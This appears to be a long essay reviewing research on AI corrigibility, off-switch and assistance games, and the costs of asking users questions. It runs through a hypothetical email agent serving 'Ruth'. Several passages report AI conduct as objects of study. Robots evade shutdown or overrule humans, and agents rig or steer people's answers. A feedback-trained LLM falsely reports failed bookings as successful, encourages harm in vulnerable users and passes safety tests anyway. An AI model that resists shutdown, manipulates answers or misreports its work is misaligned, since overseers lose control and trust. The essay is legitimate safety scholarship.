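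They also point out that the disobedient robots in their examples usually paused or sought more information, and were unlikely to carry out a plan the human had rejected. This is much less alarming than the paperclip scenario. But those robots were considering a sound set of possibilities, and the dispute over fully updated deference is largely about what happens when that set is flawed.

Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in an exchange reported in the Astral Codex Ten post. Russell replied that staying switched on to observe people is an action. If the AI is not certain that people would allow it, it has the usual reason to propose it and wait. Russell saw no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless. He also objected that the AI in the story ends up certain of something terrible only because its designers gave zero probability to everything people actually want.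 If they had ruled out the true utility function but allowed for one that was 0.1 percent different, people would still probably do far better with the AI's help than without it.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when getting more evidence is no longer worth the effort, which can happen well before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, as if it had a fixed goal. MIRI worries that under any learning rule anyone knows how to write, this average will be far from what people value. A perfect rule would produce a benevolent AI, but even that AI would not let people edit the rule. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* concludes that MIRI and CHAI disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

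Russell's point about the starting probabilities can be extended. An AI whose candidates include the true utility function might still refuse to shut down because it expects to serve people better by staying on. If it is right, people are better off by their own standards. If it is wrong, it has made an ordinary mistake, which more capable systems should make less often. On this view, the problem is a bad prior (the AI's beliefs before it sees any evidence), not the idea of making the AI uncertain.

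This diagnosis is probably correct, but designers would still have to find a learning procedure that arrives at the right values in the end, which corrigibility was supposed to spare them. People wanted an AI that would accept shutdown so that they would be safe if they got the prior wrong. An AI that accepts correction only when its prior is good doesn't give them that safety. The problem is less pressing while an agent, like Ruth's, is far from having learned all it can.

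### Errors that more answers do not fix

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming mistake can stop a robot from deferring to a human. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games. In the paper's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. The human knows which it is and tells the robot what to do. But in 10 percent of cases, a sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54.

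A robot with this error always takes the risky action, because both 2 and 54 are better than 1. Even if it works out from her orders exactly what she wants, it will still draw the wrong conclusion about what to do. The disaster occurs when the robot has the error and the risky action is the bad one, which happens 5 percent of the time and contributes −2.5 to the average result. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, people are better off without the robot.

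An off switch does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and then shut the robot down at the next step. She gets 1 if the robot is working properly and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the point where the switch works if it can, and then the human again faces an expected loss.

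Carey tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a robot that works properly shuts down, and the human gets nothing from it. If the reward exactly matches what the robot expected to get by carrying on, the robot bypasses the switch when doing so brings a slight benefit and leaves it alone when doing so brings a slight disadvantage.

The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose would catch some faulty models but not all. Carey imagines a robot that treats a better action and a worse one as the same. It sees the person repeatedly choose this single action, so its predictions look perfect. Once the trial is over, it keeps picking the worse one. Ruth's agent could make the same mistake if it recorded a warm phone call and a two-line email both as "invitation declined". It could then log a year of correct predictions even though Ruth's relatives were noticing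 a change.

These cases and their probabilities are invented, so they do not show how often such faults occur, only that a reason to ask based on the agent's own calculations is no more reliable than those calculations. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post makes a similar point about human error, arguing that an agent can cope with an irrational person if it knows exactly how she is irrational, and that the greater danger is a mistaken model of her. In the second row of the table above, the agent does better by deferring to Ruth if she errs less than about 4 percent of the time. If she errs 1 percent of the time but the agent believes she errs 10 percent of the time, it will overrule her when it should not.

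Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small and simple enough for programmers to verify, and should keep working even if the rest of the system is full of errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the mechanism. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, but does not offer a design.

### Agents that may not want to learn

The logic of Theorem 1 comes from the result that free information never makes a decision-maker expect to do worse. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth examines the assumptions behind that result and gives two reasons why an agent uncertain about human preferences might still not defer.

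The first is that the agent may not value learning. The theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Some other decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and agents that follow them sometimes avoid evidence because it might mislead them. Designers might have good reasons to build such an agent, since many people are cautious in the same way. Also, no computer can follow the standard updating rule exactly in complex problems, so an advanced agent should allow for the chance that it will update badly. Neth points out that if there is any such chance, there is some situation in which the agent should refuse free information, but this doesn't show that Ruth's agent will often face such situations.

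The second reason is more practical, because it requires only that the person's answer be imperfect. Neth adapts Russell's hotel example, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive room for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90 percent sure she would want the room. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2 percent chance that her answer is misleading, Rob does better to book without asking. Her answer could mislead because she misspoke, because Rob misheard her, or because she lied about her preferences, as people sometimes do even to themselves.

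At the same level of confidence, Ruth's agent could tolerate errors up to 31 percent of the time because the stakes are higher. Ruth loses 40 from a wrong letter, while Alice loses only 5 on average from an unwanted hotel room, so her veto can prevent little. Neth's figure therefore doesn't show how fragile deference is in general, although an agent that is confident enough will reach the same point at any fixed stakes.

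Neth also separates learning from deferring. If the chance of a misleading answer is 2 percent, Rob is willing to hear what Alice thinks but objects to being bound by her answer. It would book the room whatever she said. An agent could satisfy the theorem about free information by asking Ruth for her view every time and ignoring it.

Neth accepts that if Rob's prior is reasonable, Rob is right not to defer, since Alice's refusal is probably a mistake. But the off-switch game was supposed to make AI safe without requiring designers to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying a good prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth borrows Russell's example of an AI whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. A confident AI that expected some noise in people's answers might go ahead without asking.

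Neth sees a dilemma in trying to prove that AI will defer. Strong assumptions allow useful guarantees that may not apply to real systems, while weaker assumptions apply more widely but guarantee very little. This is a stronger objection to claims of proof than to asking people about their preferences. An agent may defer in most cases even if no theorem ensures it, but Neth argues that we have no good reason to assume the exceptions will be rare.

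### When the AI knows things the person does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues relax this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025) and find that an AI may bypass even a perfectly rational person whose interests it fully shares.

Their main example is a woman who wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI writes code that works properly with just one of the versions, and only the AI can see which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

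| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks the user before running anything. She cannot see what kind of code it has, so she does best to refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has 2.0. The average value is then 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Legacy code does little harm on the wrong system, and when the AI does ask, she can infer that the code is modern and give a better-informed answer.

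Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if it has no relevant information beyond what the human has, and that it never needs to defer if the human has nothing to add to what the AI sees. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can, surprisingly, make the AI ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the human see the full version number instead of just the first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the AI then asks about only one of its two kinds of code instead of both.

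Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, at least one best policy is for it to always defer. In the file example, a one-word message, "legacy" or "modern", would be enough, and the average payoff would rise to 2. If the human can tell the AI everything she has observed, it never needs her approval. But when messages are too limited to convey everything, letting the AI say more can lead it to defer less.

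This matters for Ruth because her agent has read every email she received this year, including those she hasn't read. It may know that the conference organisers have already printed her name on the programme. If it asks "Shall I decline the wedding?" without telling her this, her answer will be less useful than it could be. The obvious remedy is to show her the relevant facts, although the results on limited messages mean that explaining a little more will not always lead the agent to ask more often.

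The model still assumes that feedback is free and that the game lasts a single round. Garber and colleagues leave open how often their more surprising examples would arise in practice. The AI in this model bypasses the human because doing so is better for her according to their shared payoffs, but those payoffs may not capture everything she cares about. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists conditions under which an agent that is uncertain about values will respect shutdown. Ruth's agent could not count on two of them: that it knows what the human has observed, and that she never asks for shutdown unnecessarily.

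### Asking from uncertainty and asking as a commitment

All these objections apply to an agent that asks because it expects the answer to improve its decisions. Designers could instead commit the agent to asking whether or not it expects to learn anything. Carey's hard-coded shutdown is a simple commitment of this kind. Christiano's suggestion that a robot learn its user's preferences about how it makes decisions is, in effect, another, if the user wants to be consulted.

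*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) sets out a more elaborate version, in which the agent has five separate utility functions covering deference, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, avoiding large side effects, and the task itself. They are strictly ranked, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure of deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the game that Garber and colleagues study. An agent that only maximises expected reward, however, is shown not to be corrigible in a setting where shutdown earns nothing and tampering with its own reward earns more than any honest work.

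Max Harms, another researcher, proposes an AI whose ultimate goal is to empower the person in charge without manipulating them. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a December 2025 post, compares this with MIRI's original idea of an agent that permanently understands that it may be flawed. Such an agent would have to become confident about the world but never about certain parts of its own reasoning. According to the post, this is possible in principle but very hard to achieve in a realistic system.

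An agent committed to deferring to Ruth keeps doing so after her error rate passes the limits in the table, so she keeps control but has to live with her mistakes. That may be acceptable when a tired adult is deciding about a wedding, but it would not be for the toddler in the car, so designers would have to decide in advance whose answers count. Learning does not weaken the commitment, because the agent never asked in order to learn. Neth's cases of agents that avoid information lose their force for the same reason, provided that the commitment outranks the agent's other goals.

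Misspecification is still a threat, although an agent with a wrong model of Ruth's family would still have to show her the letter. The commitment itself may be faulty, or the agent's other goals may give it a reason to get around the rule, as Carey's robot does. It might, for instance, classify the letter as routine mail that needs no approval. Private information also remains a problem, because an agent can ask Ruth as required and still leave out what she needs to know. Nayebi's separate requirement of truthfulness addresses part of this problem.

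It is uncertain whether a trained commitment to deference would last. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find there and still know little about how the ship will handle an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The post argues that an AI could pass every test of deference and still abandon it after years of research and hard thought about its own goals. It gives this kind of trial and error a close to zero chance of success, but acknowledges that the estimate rests on informal guesses about how future systems will work inside. The argument also concerns AI that improves itself, which is very different from an assistant that answers mail.

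A lasting commitment to ask has a drawback that asking out of uncertainty avoids. Unless the designers also gave Ruth a way to relax the rule, her agent would ask her as many questions in the tenth year as in the first, including ones it could have answered itself.

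## Models of costly questions and changing preferences

Even a short question takes Ruth half a minute and interrupts her train of thought, which most of the models so far leave out. Suppose each question subtracts 1, on the scale where a welcome refusal letter is worth 10. At the original stakes, asking was worth 4 when her agent was 90 percent sure, so it should still ask. When it was 99 percent sure, asking was worth only 0.4, so it should send the letter without asking. Once the interruption is counted, an agent stops asking well before it is certain, unless the stakes rise or Ruth's preferences change.

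### Several agents and one person

The cost of a question also depends on what else is waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one human. Each agent has a task that lacks one piece of information, such as an unstated preference or deadline. In each period it can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If an agent finds the information first, it withdraws its question. The aim is to keep down the total cost of delays, searches, interruptions and answering time.

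Searching becomes less promising with each failure. Let p be the probability that the records contain the information, and α the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

The numerator is the probability that the information is there, that k searches missed it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability of k failures in a row for any reason. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance of success falls from 30 percent on the first search to 21 percent after one failure and 4 percent after four. In an example with these figures, the person is available half the time, each period of delay costs 1 and each search costs 0.1. An agent that has submitted its question should keep searching while it waits, but stop after five failed searches. It should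 submit the question at once if interrupting her costs 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if it costs 8.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. In one example, one extra unit of work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention.

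They also prove that no method of scoring each agent's question separately can always put the questions in the best order. Suppose Ruth has three agents. The first has an urgent question, and a search of her email has a 75 percent chance of answering it. The second has a less urgent question, and a search has only a 10 percent chance of answering it. The third has a minor question that only Ruth can answer. If only the first two are waiting, the expected total cost is slightly lower if she answers the first agent's question first (6.100 against 6.135). If the third is waiting too, the expected total cost is lower if she starts with the second agent's question (7.360 against 7.650). The first agent can search her email meanwhile and will probably find its answer, which leaves Ruth free to answer the third agent. The first two questions are the same in both cases, so a score based on each question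 alone cannot give the right order in both.

Their alternative policy estimates how much the two tasks in each pair would delay each other by sharing the person. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07 percent above the lowest possible. They also compared it with three standard rules.

| Rule | Average saving from the new policy |
|---|---|
| Never search, and ask the most urgent question first | 18% |
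| Never search, and ask in random order | 31% |
| Search once, then ask | 29% |

Asking without searching cost only 6 percent more than the optimum when the person was always available, but 60 percent more when she was available a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents choose suppliers, with a script in place of the human. When the human was rarely available and searching was expensive, the new policy cost 11 percent less on average than one that ignored the other agents' needs, though the results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks.

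The model assumes that the human's answers and anything a search finds are always correct. If Ruth's agent finds an old email in which she wrote that she hates weddings, that would count as a correct answer in the model. The model also assumes that an agent never acts on a guess, so it cannot settle whether Ruth's agent should act on its guess about the wedding. The model's results are more useful for missing facts, like the date of a delivery, than for preferences.

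### Which questions are worth asking

An agent that may guess needs a way to compare a question's benefit with its cost. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, give a robot a range of possible reward functions and a probability for each. Before acting, the robot considers various pairs of actions it could ask the person to choose between. For each pair, it works out how its beliefs would change after either answer and how good its best action would then be. In simplified notation, the value of a question is

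Σ Pr(answer) × max E[value of action | answer] − max E[value of action]

The first term averages over the possible answers, and the second is what the robot expects if it acts on what it already knows. The robot asks the most valuable question it has found if that question's value exceeds a fixed threshold. If Ruth never makes mistakes, this formula gives the same figures as before. Myers and colleagues instead assume that people are noisily rational, so the formula automatically gives unreliable answers less value.

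This differs from asking whenever the agent is unsure. Ruth's agent may not know whether she prefers cream or white notepaper, but the answer would hardly matter. In a driving simulation where people could differ over lanes, speed and following distance, the method scored higher with fewer questions than robots that asked when most uncertain or at random. Myers and colleagues also report that people in a user study preferred its questions and its driving.

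The designers set the threshold by trying values until the robot asks about as many questions as they want, not by measuring how disruptive an interruption is. The method also evaluates each question as if it were the last, so it undervalues answers that would help it ask better questions later. According to Wang and colleagues, a later method, published by Dong and others in 2026, weighs the expected gain from a question against the mental effort of answering it.

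That effort can be large if the agent asks for approval of a complicated plan. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study an assistant whose user may reject a good proposal because it is too hard to check. In their model, the user accepts with probability

σ(κ[ΔV − ρg(d)])

ΔV is how much the proposal would improve things for her, d is how far it departs from the current situation, and g(d) is how hard a change of that size is to check. ρ is how much that difficulty puts her off, κ is how consistently she responds, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A bigger change must therefore offer a bigger improvement to have the same chance of acceptance.

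Ruth may refuse a plan because she dislikes it or because she couldn't face reading it. If her agent suggests reorganising her whole spring and she says no, the agent should hesitate to conclude that she likes the spring as it is. Zhu and colleagues prove that she will probably reject the proposals that reveal most about ρ. In one of their examples, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, the improvement equals the distance d, and the difficulty grows as d². She is then equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at distance 2, but the most informative proposal is at about distance 3, and she would accept it only about 18 percent of the time.

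They tested a planner that looks two proposals ahead and considers what each answer would reveal. With simulated users who found large changes hard to evaluate, it reached the user's preferred goal 51.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.5 percent for an assistant that learned about the user but thought only one step ahead. When large changes were easy to evaluate, the planner had no advantage. The score depended only on where the user ended up, so it did not count the effort users spent on proposals they were likely to reject. An agent that learned about Ruth this way might well exhaust her before she reached her preferred goal.

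### Preferences that drift by themselves

Better questions make an agent surer of the answer, and once it is sure enough, it stops asking. That holds if Ruth's preferences stay the same. But human values continue to change, as the DeepMind researchers pointed out, and a simple model shows how much this can matter.

Suppose Ruth tells her agent that work comes before family occasions, and that each month there is a 2 percent chance that she changes her mind, in either direction. After t months without new evidence, the probability that her answer still holds is

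½ + ½(1 − 2 × 0.02)^t

The agent has a refusal ready that is worth 10 if her answer still holds and −40 if it doesn't.

| Months since her answer | Probability it still holds | Value of acting without asking | Value added by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 89% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 81% | 0.3 | 7.7 |
| 24 | 69% | 0 (does nothing) | 6.9 |

If a question costs her 1 and such decisions keep coming up, the agent should check again after two months. If she changes her mind only a tenth as often, it can wait thirteen months. In both cases it needs to keep asking, because what it knows about her goes out of date however much older data it has.

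The monthly rates are invented, and a person's attitude to her family may be far more stable than her taste in restaurants. The argument also supports gathering any fresh evidence, including by observation. An agent that sees Ruth choose between work and dinner with friends every week can track that preference without asking. It has more reason to ask about matters that rarely come up, such as weddings, because it has little behaviour to observe.

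*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a repeated game in which preferences can change between rounds. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only her action before choosing its own. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair's total reward with a benchmark of about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed joint strategy would have earned. They prove that the total shortfall from this benchmark after T rounds grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), or roughly √T if the two agree beforehand on how sequences of her actions correspond to strategies for the assistant. If the best possible reward in a round is 1, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.1 per round in the first case and 0.01 in the second, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

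No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than this 63 percent unless RP = NP, which would mean that computers using random choices could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

An assistant that has learned to play this game well still depends on the human. It has learned how to interpret her actions and respond to them, so it needs a new signal from her in every round. This gives some support to the case for continued consultation, although a signal can be any action and need not be an answer to a question.

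The guarantees depend on the strong assumption that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. The preferences can vary in any pattern, but not in response to what the assistant does. The researchers prove that without this assumption, there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well. An agent that reads Ruth's mail, books her travel and suggests weekend plans could easily violate the assumption by influencing her preferences.

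### Agents that gain by steering the answers

An agent that can affect a person's answers might aim for the ones that are easiest to satisfy. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) illustrates this with an agent that considers two values equally likely to be correct, baking people cakes and killing them. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and can ask which value is correct before acting.

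Suppose the agent already knows that, if it asks, the answer will be "cake". After asking, it would care only about cake, so it would bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split between cake and death, so it expects to score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by causing three deaths. It therefore avoids asking. Although it can predict the answer perfectly, its values change only when someone gives the answer. If cakes were the easier option, it would want to ask, and would even make sacrifices to get someone to say "cake".

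Christiano's delivery robot avoided its user because it judged the future by its current beliefs. Armstrong's agent correctly foresees that its values will change and still avoids the question, so taking future observations into account is not enough to prevent this avoidance. Armstrong proposes a further condition, "conservation of expected ethics", which requires that, whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each set of values later equals the probability it gives that set now. An answer can still change these probabilities completely, but the agent cannot predict the direction of the change.

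The condition has a loophole. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to bring about, and expects to hear that "the moral value is the hard one". That answer doesn't favour cake over death, so it satisfies the condition, but the agent would still rather not hear it. Armstrong therefore also requires the condition to hold given any fact about the world.

An agent could influence answers without lying. Armstrong lists methods such as choosing whom to ask, asking when people are tired, using ambiguous words and picking examples that bring out the desired reaction. More extreme methods include bribes, threats and taking over the channel that carries the answers. Ruth's agent might bring up the wedding just after a tense call between Ruth and her mother, when Ruth is most likely to say no.

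*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turns these ideas into definitions. A learning process is "riggable" if the agent's choices can shift what it expects to learn, and "uninfluenceable" if the agent is only discovering facts that its actions do not change. In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, or a doctor, which is worth 1 under the doctor's. The child will adopt whatever the parent says. If the child knows that Mother would say banker and Father would say doctor, then choosing whom to ask also chooses the answer. The child will ask Mother even with a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

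The researchers built a small grid version in which an agent can walk to either parent and then to money or a stethoscope. They compared an ordinary learner with one that pursued whatever Mother would say if it went to ask her, whether or not it went.

| Situation | What the ordinary learner does | Its reward, by Mother's answer | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say banker, Father doctor | Walks to Mother to hear what it already knows | 9.5 | 9.9 |
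| Both would say doctor | Asks neither and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The parents' answers are unknown and independent | Asks Father because he is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the middle row, the ordinary learner calculates its own score as 4.9 because, without an answer, it still counts becoming a banker as half right. Someone who looked only at that score would think it was doing well. The top row shows that frequent questions prove little, since this agent asks one only to get official permission.

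The agent in the right-hand column avoids these failures because its goal depends on an answer it cannot alter. Ruth's agent would need a goal that depends on what she would have said if it had not been trying to persuade her, which is hard to specify. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the designers would have to define "asking" and "parent" rigorously in advance, and that a learning process people can modify at run-time "will almost certainly be riggable". This is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to keep consulting people, because their ability to correct it while it works also gives it something to manipulate.

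Rohin Shah offered a less abstract example in a comment on a 2018 post by Armstrong, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. The designers of an agent make sure that asking before doing something always earns more reward than doing it without asking. The agent can ask a person whether he wants to try heroin or simply give it to him. If it gives him heroin, it will see his ecstasy and learn a reward function that assigns 5 to giving it without asking and 7 to asking first. If it asks, he will say no, and it will learn a function that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Asking scores higher under both functions, but the agent gives him the heroin without asking because it will earn 5 that way and only 1 by asking.

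Shah wondered whether the agent could act on its current estimate of the reward function and update only after seeing the result. The reply was that the estimate depends on the agent's actions.

An assistance agent that treats the person's values as an unknown fact has a better defence. Suppose it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that heroin is worth 5 to him and a 60 percent chance that it is worth −5. The expected value of giving it to him is then 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. If the agent knows that heroin makes people look ecstatic whatever they value, it won't expect his ecstasy to show that giving him the drug was right. But this defence works only if the agent's designers have correctly modelled what his reactions reveal. It also assumes that his values are fixed, and heroin can change what a person wants.

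### Preferences before and after influence

If the agent changes what someone wants, then accurate answers before and after the change will conflict. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which answers the AI should act on. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than getting her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied with a result that might have horrified her at the start.

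Carroll and colleagues model a person whose reward function can change at every step, partly in response to the AI. In one example, an AI decides whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure is worth 100 to him. If there are at least three exposures, an AI that adds up his reactions as they occur does better by converting him.

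They compare eight possible objectives for the AI. Five of them bring out the choice most clearly, assuming that Bob starts out opposed to conspiracy theories:

| Preferences that count | What the AI does to Bob | General problem |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Converts him | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Those he has at the end | Converts him | His earlier objections count for nothing |
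| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Someone who starts with harmful views gets help keeping them |
| Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | The AI gives up on helping him improve on that path |
| All of them, with inaction as the minimum standard | Leaves him alone | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

The other three objectives are to look only one step ahead, to forbid any influence on preferences, and to select one set of preferences as the correct one. All eight objectives either allow influence that people might object to or make the AI too cautious to be very useful. Looking less far ahead rules out slow campaigns of persuasion, but it also makes the AI ignore delayed harm. A system that considers only the next click will recommend clickbait, even though the user later loses trust in the system.

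Prioritizing a person's original preferences does not reliably prevent influence either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, and his assistant can motivate him to become one, but he hates it once he does. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues add that mathematics alone cannot determine which influence is legitimate. Changing the story about Bob while keeping the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, much as a good teacher may change what students care about. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

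Their analysis implies a limit to what repeated asking can achieve. If Ruth's priorities change without her agent's influence, asking her again will reveal the change. But if her agent has spent a year filling her evenings with work and she has come to like it, she will only endorse what the agent has done. Carroll and colleagues make this point about retraining. Even if an AI regularly collected new preferences, Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories once he had been converted to them. To detect the change in Ruth, someone would have to compare her new answers with her old ones and consider how she came to change her mind. Her agent is badly placed to judge this if it benefits from the new answers.

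### Models trained on approval

The agents in these examples deliberately plan to steer people, but training can produce similar behaviour without any such plan. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they adjusted the model towards responses that earned good ratings and away from those that earned bad ones. The model had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start.

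In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the problem. Within a few rounds, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view it detected, however extreme.

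The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage harmful behaviour in them, while treating everyone else appropriately. A check based on average behaviour could easily miss this. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. When the researchers gave the models a private space to reason, their reasoning mostly rationalised whatever the training had rewarded, with some signs of deliberate strategy.

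Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using other language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These results show that the danger is possible but don't measure how common it is. Other language models played the users, and the researchers wrote cues about gullibility or dependence on the chatbot into the vulnerable users' descriptions. They concede that one setting, in which harmful choices led to good experiences and then to higher ratings, was unrealistic. The model behind the chatbot was small and is now old, though they expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective.

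Milder versions of the problem appear to occur outside the laboratory. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve people's long-term well-being, notes that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. It also describes reports of assistants that kept affirming the interpretations of users who were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them, without suggesting ordinary explanations. It attributes the pattern to preference ratings that reward affirmation, so that models trained on them fail to distinguish emotional support from agreement.

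Other recent work looks for the source of the flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chatbots on people's judgements. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces sycophancy from preference data to models that adapt to individual users. It cites a 2026 *Nature* article reporting that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, and another study reporting that interaction context often increases sycophancy. If the same is true of a year of shared history, an agent that knows Ruth well may also be more inclined to tell her what she wants to hear.

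How an agent consults people affects how much it can gain by influencing their answers. If Ruth's agent learns from her ratings of its finished work, it can raise its score by telling her that the talk was a triumph and leaving out the cousin's hurt reply. If it has to show her the invitation and the draft before sending anything, it can hide less, though it still chooses when to ask and how to word the question.

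## Experiments on how well people know their own preferences

An agent that shows Ruth the invitation and the draft still depends on her knowing what she wants. The argument's first premise, that people are the best source on their own values, more or less assumes they have this knowledge. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades, and some of their results cast doubt on it.

Which results matter depends on whether Ruth needs to know what she wants now, how she will feel later, or what she would endorse on reflection. Tonight she may want to give the talk. She can only predict how she would feel in June, looking at photographs of the wedding she missed. After a week's thought, she might conclude that she ought to go to the wedding, even though she would enjoy the conference more. Most of the experiments test predictions of feelings. Some test present wants, by checking whether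 people choose consistently or recognise their own choices. Almost none test what people would endorse on reflection, which is closest to what Irving and Askell mean by values.

### Predicting one's own feelings

An affective forecast is a prediction of how one will feel. Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, divide it into predictions about whether the feeling will be pleasant, which emotions it will involve, how strong they will be and how long they will last. People can usually tell whether an event will feel good or bad, but in many studies they overestimate how strongly and for how long it will affect them. This error is called the impact bias.

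In a 1998 study at the University of Texas at Austin, 194 students who had never been through a romantic breakup predicted how happy they would be, in general, two months after one. Their average prediction was 3.89 on a seven-point scale. But 36 students whose relationships had ended within the past two months rated their happiness at 5.42, about the same as the 5.27 reported by those who had never had a breakup. Predictions about new relationships were much more accurate. Single students predicted a rating of 5.79 six months into a new relationship, and students in relationships of up to six months reported 5.91.

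The study compared one group's predictions with another group's experiences, which weakens it. Some of the students who had been through a breakup had presumably ended the relationship themselves, while those making predictions may have imagined being left. Later studies that followed the same people from before the event to after it often found the bias too.

One common explanation is that people who imagine an event forget what else will be going on. Ruth pictures her empty chair at the reception but not the two weeks of ordinary work that follow. People also underestimate how quickly they adjust. In an experiment on college sports, fans made more moderate forecasts of their feelings if they first described in detail how they would spend the days after the match. An agent could ask Ruth to describe her plans for the days after the reception before she answers.

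### A dispute over what the question means

Some of the bias may come from how researchers ask their questions. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later, they rate how happy they are, but the researchers don't mention the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected in *Accuracy and Artifact* that people take the first question to be about the event itself. If so, researchers are comparing answers to two different questions.

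Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, one study asked 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain to predict how happy they would be if Obama won. McCain supporters expected to be at about 3 on a nine-point scale. After the election, the McCain supporters who rated their happiness in general were far happier than they had predicted, while those who rated how happy they felt about Obama's victory were almost exactly as unhappy as they had expected. Across both camps, the correlation between predicted and later happiness was 0.89 for the question about the election and 0.30 for the general one, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

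In a second group, 99 students answered the general forecasting question and then explained how they had understood it. About three quarters said they took it to mean how they would feel when the election came to mind.

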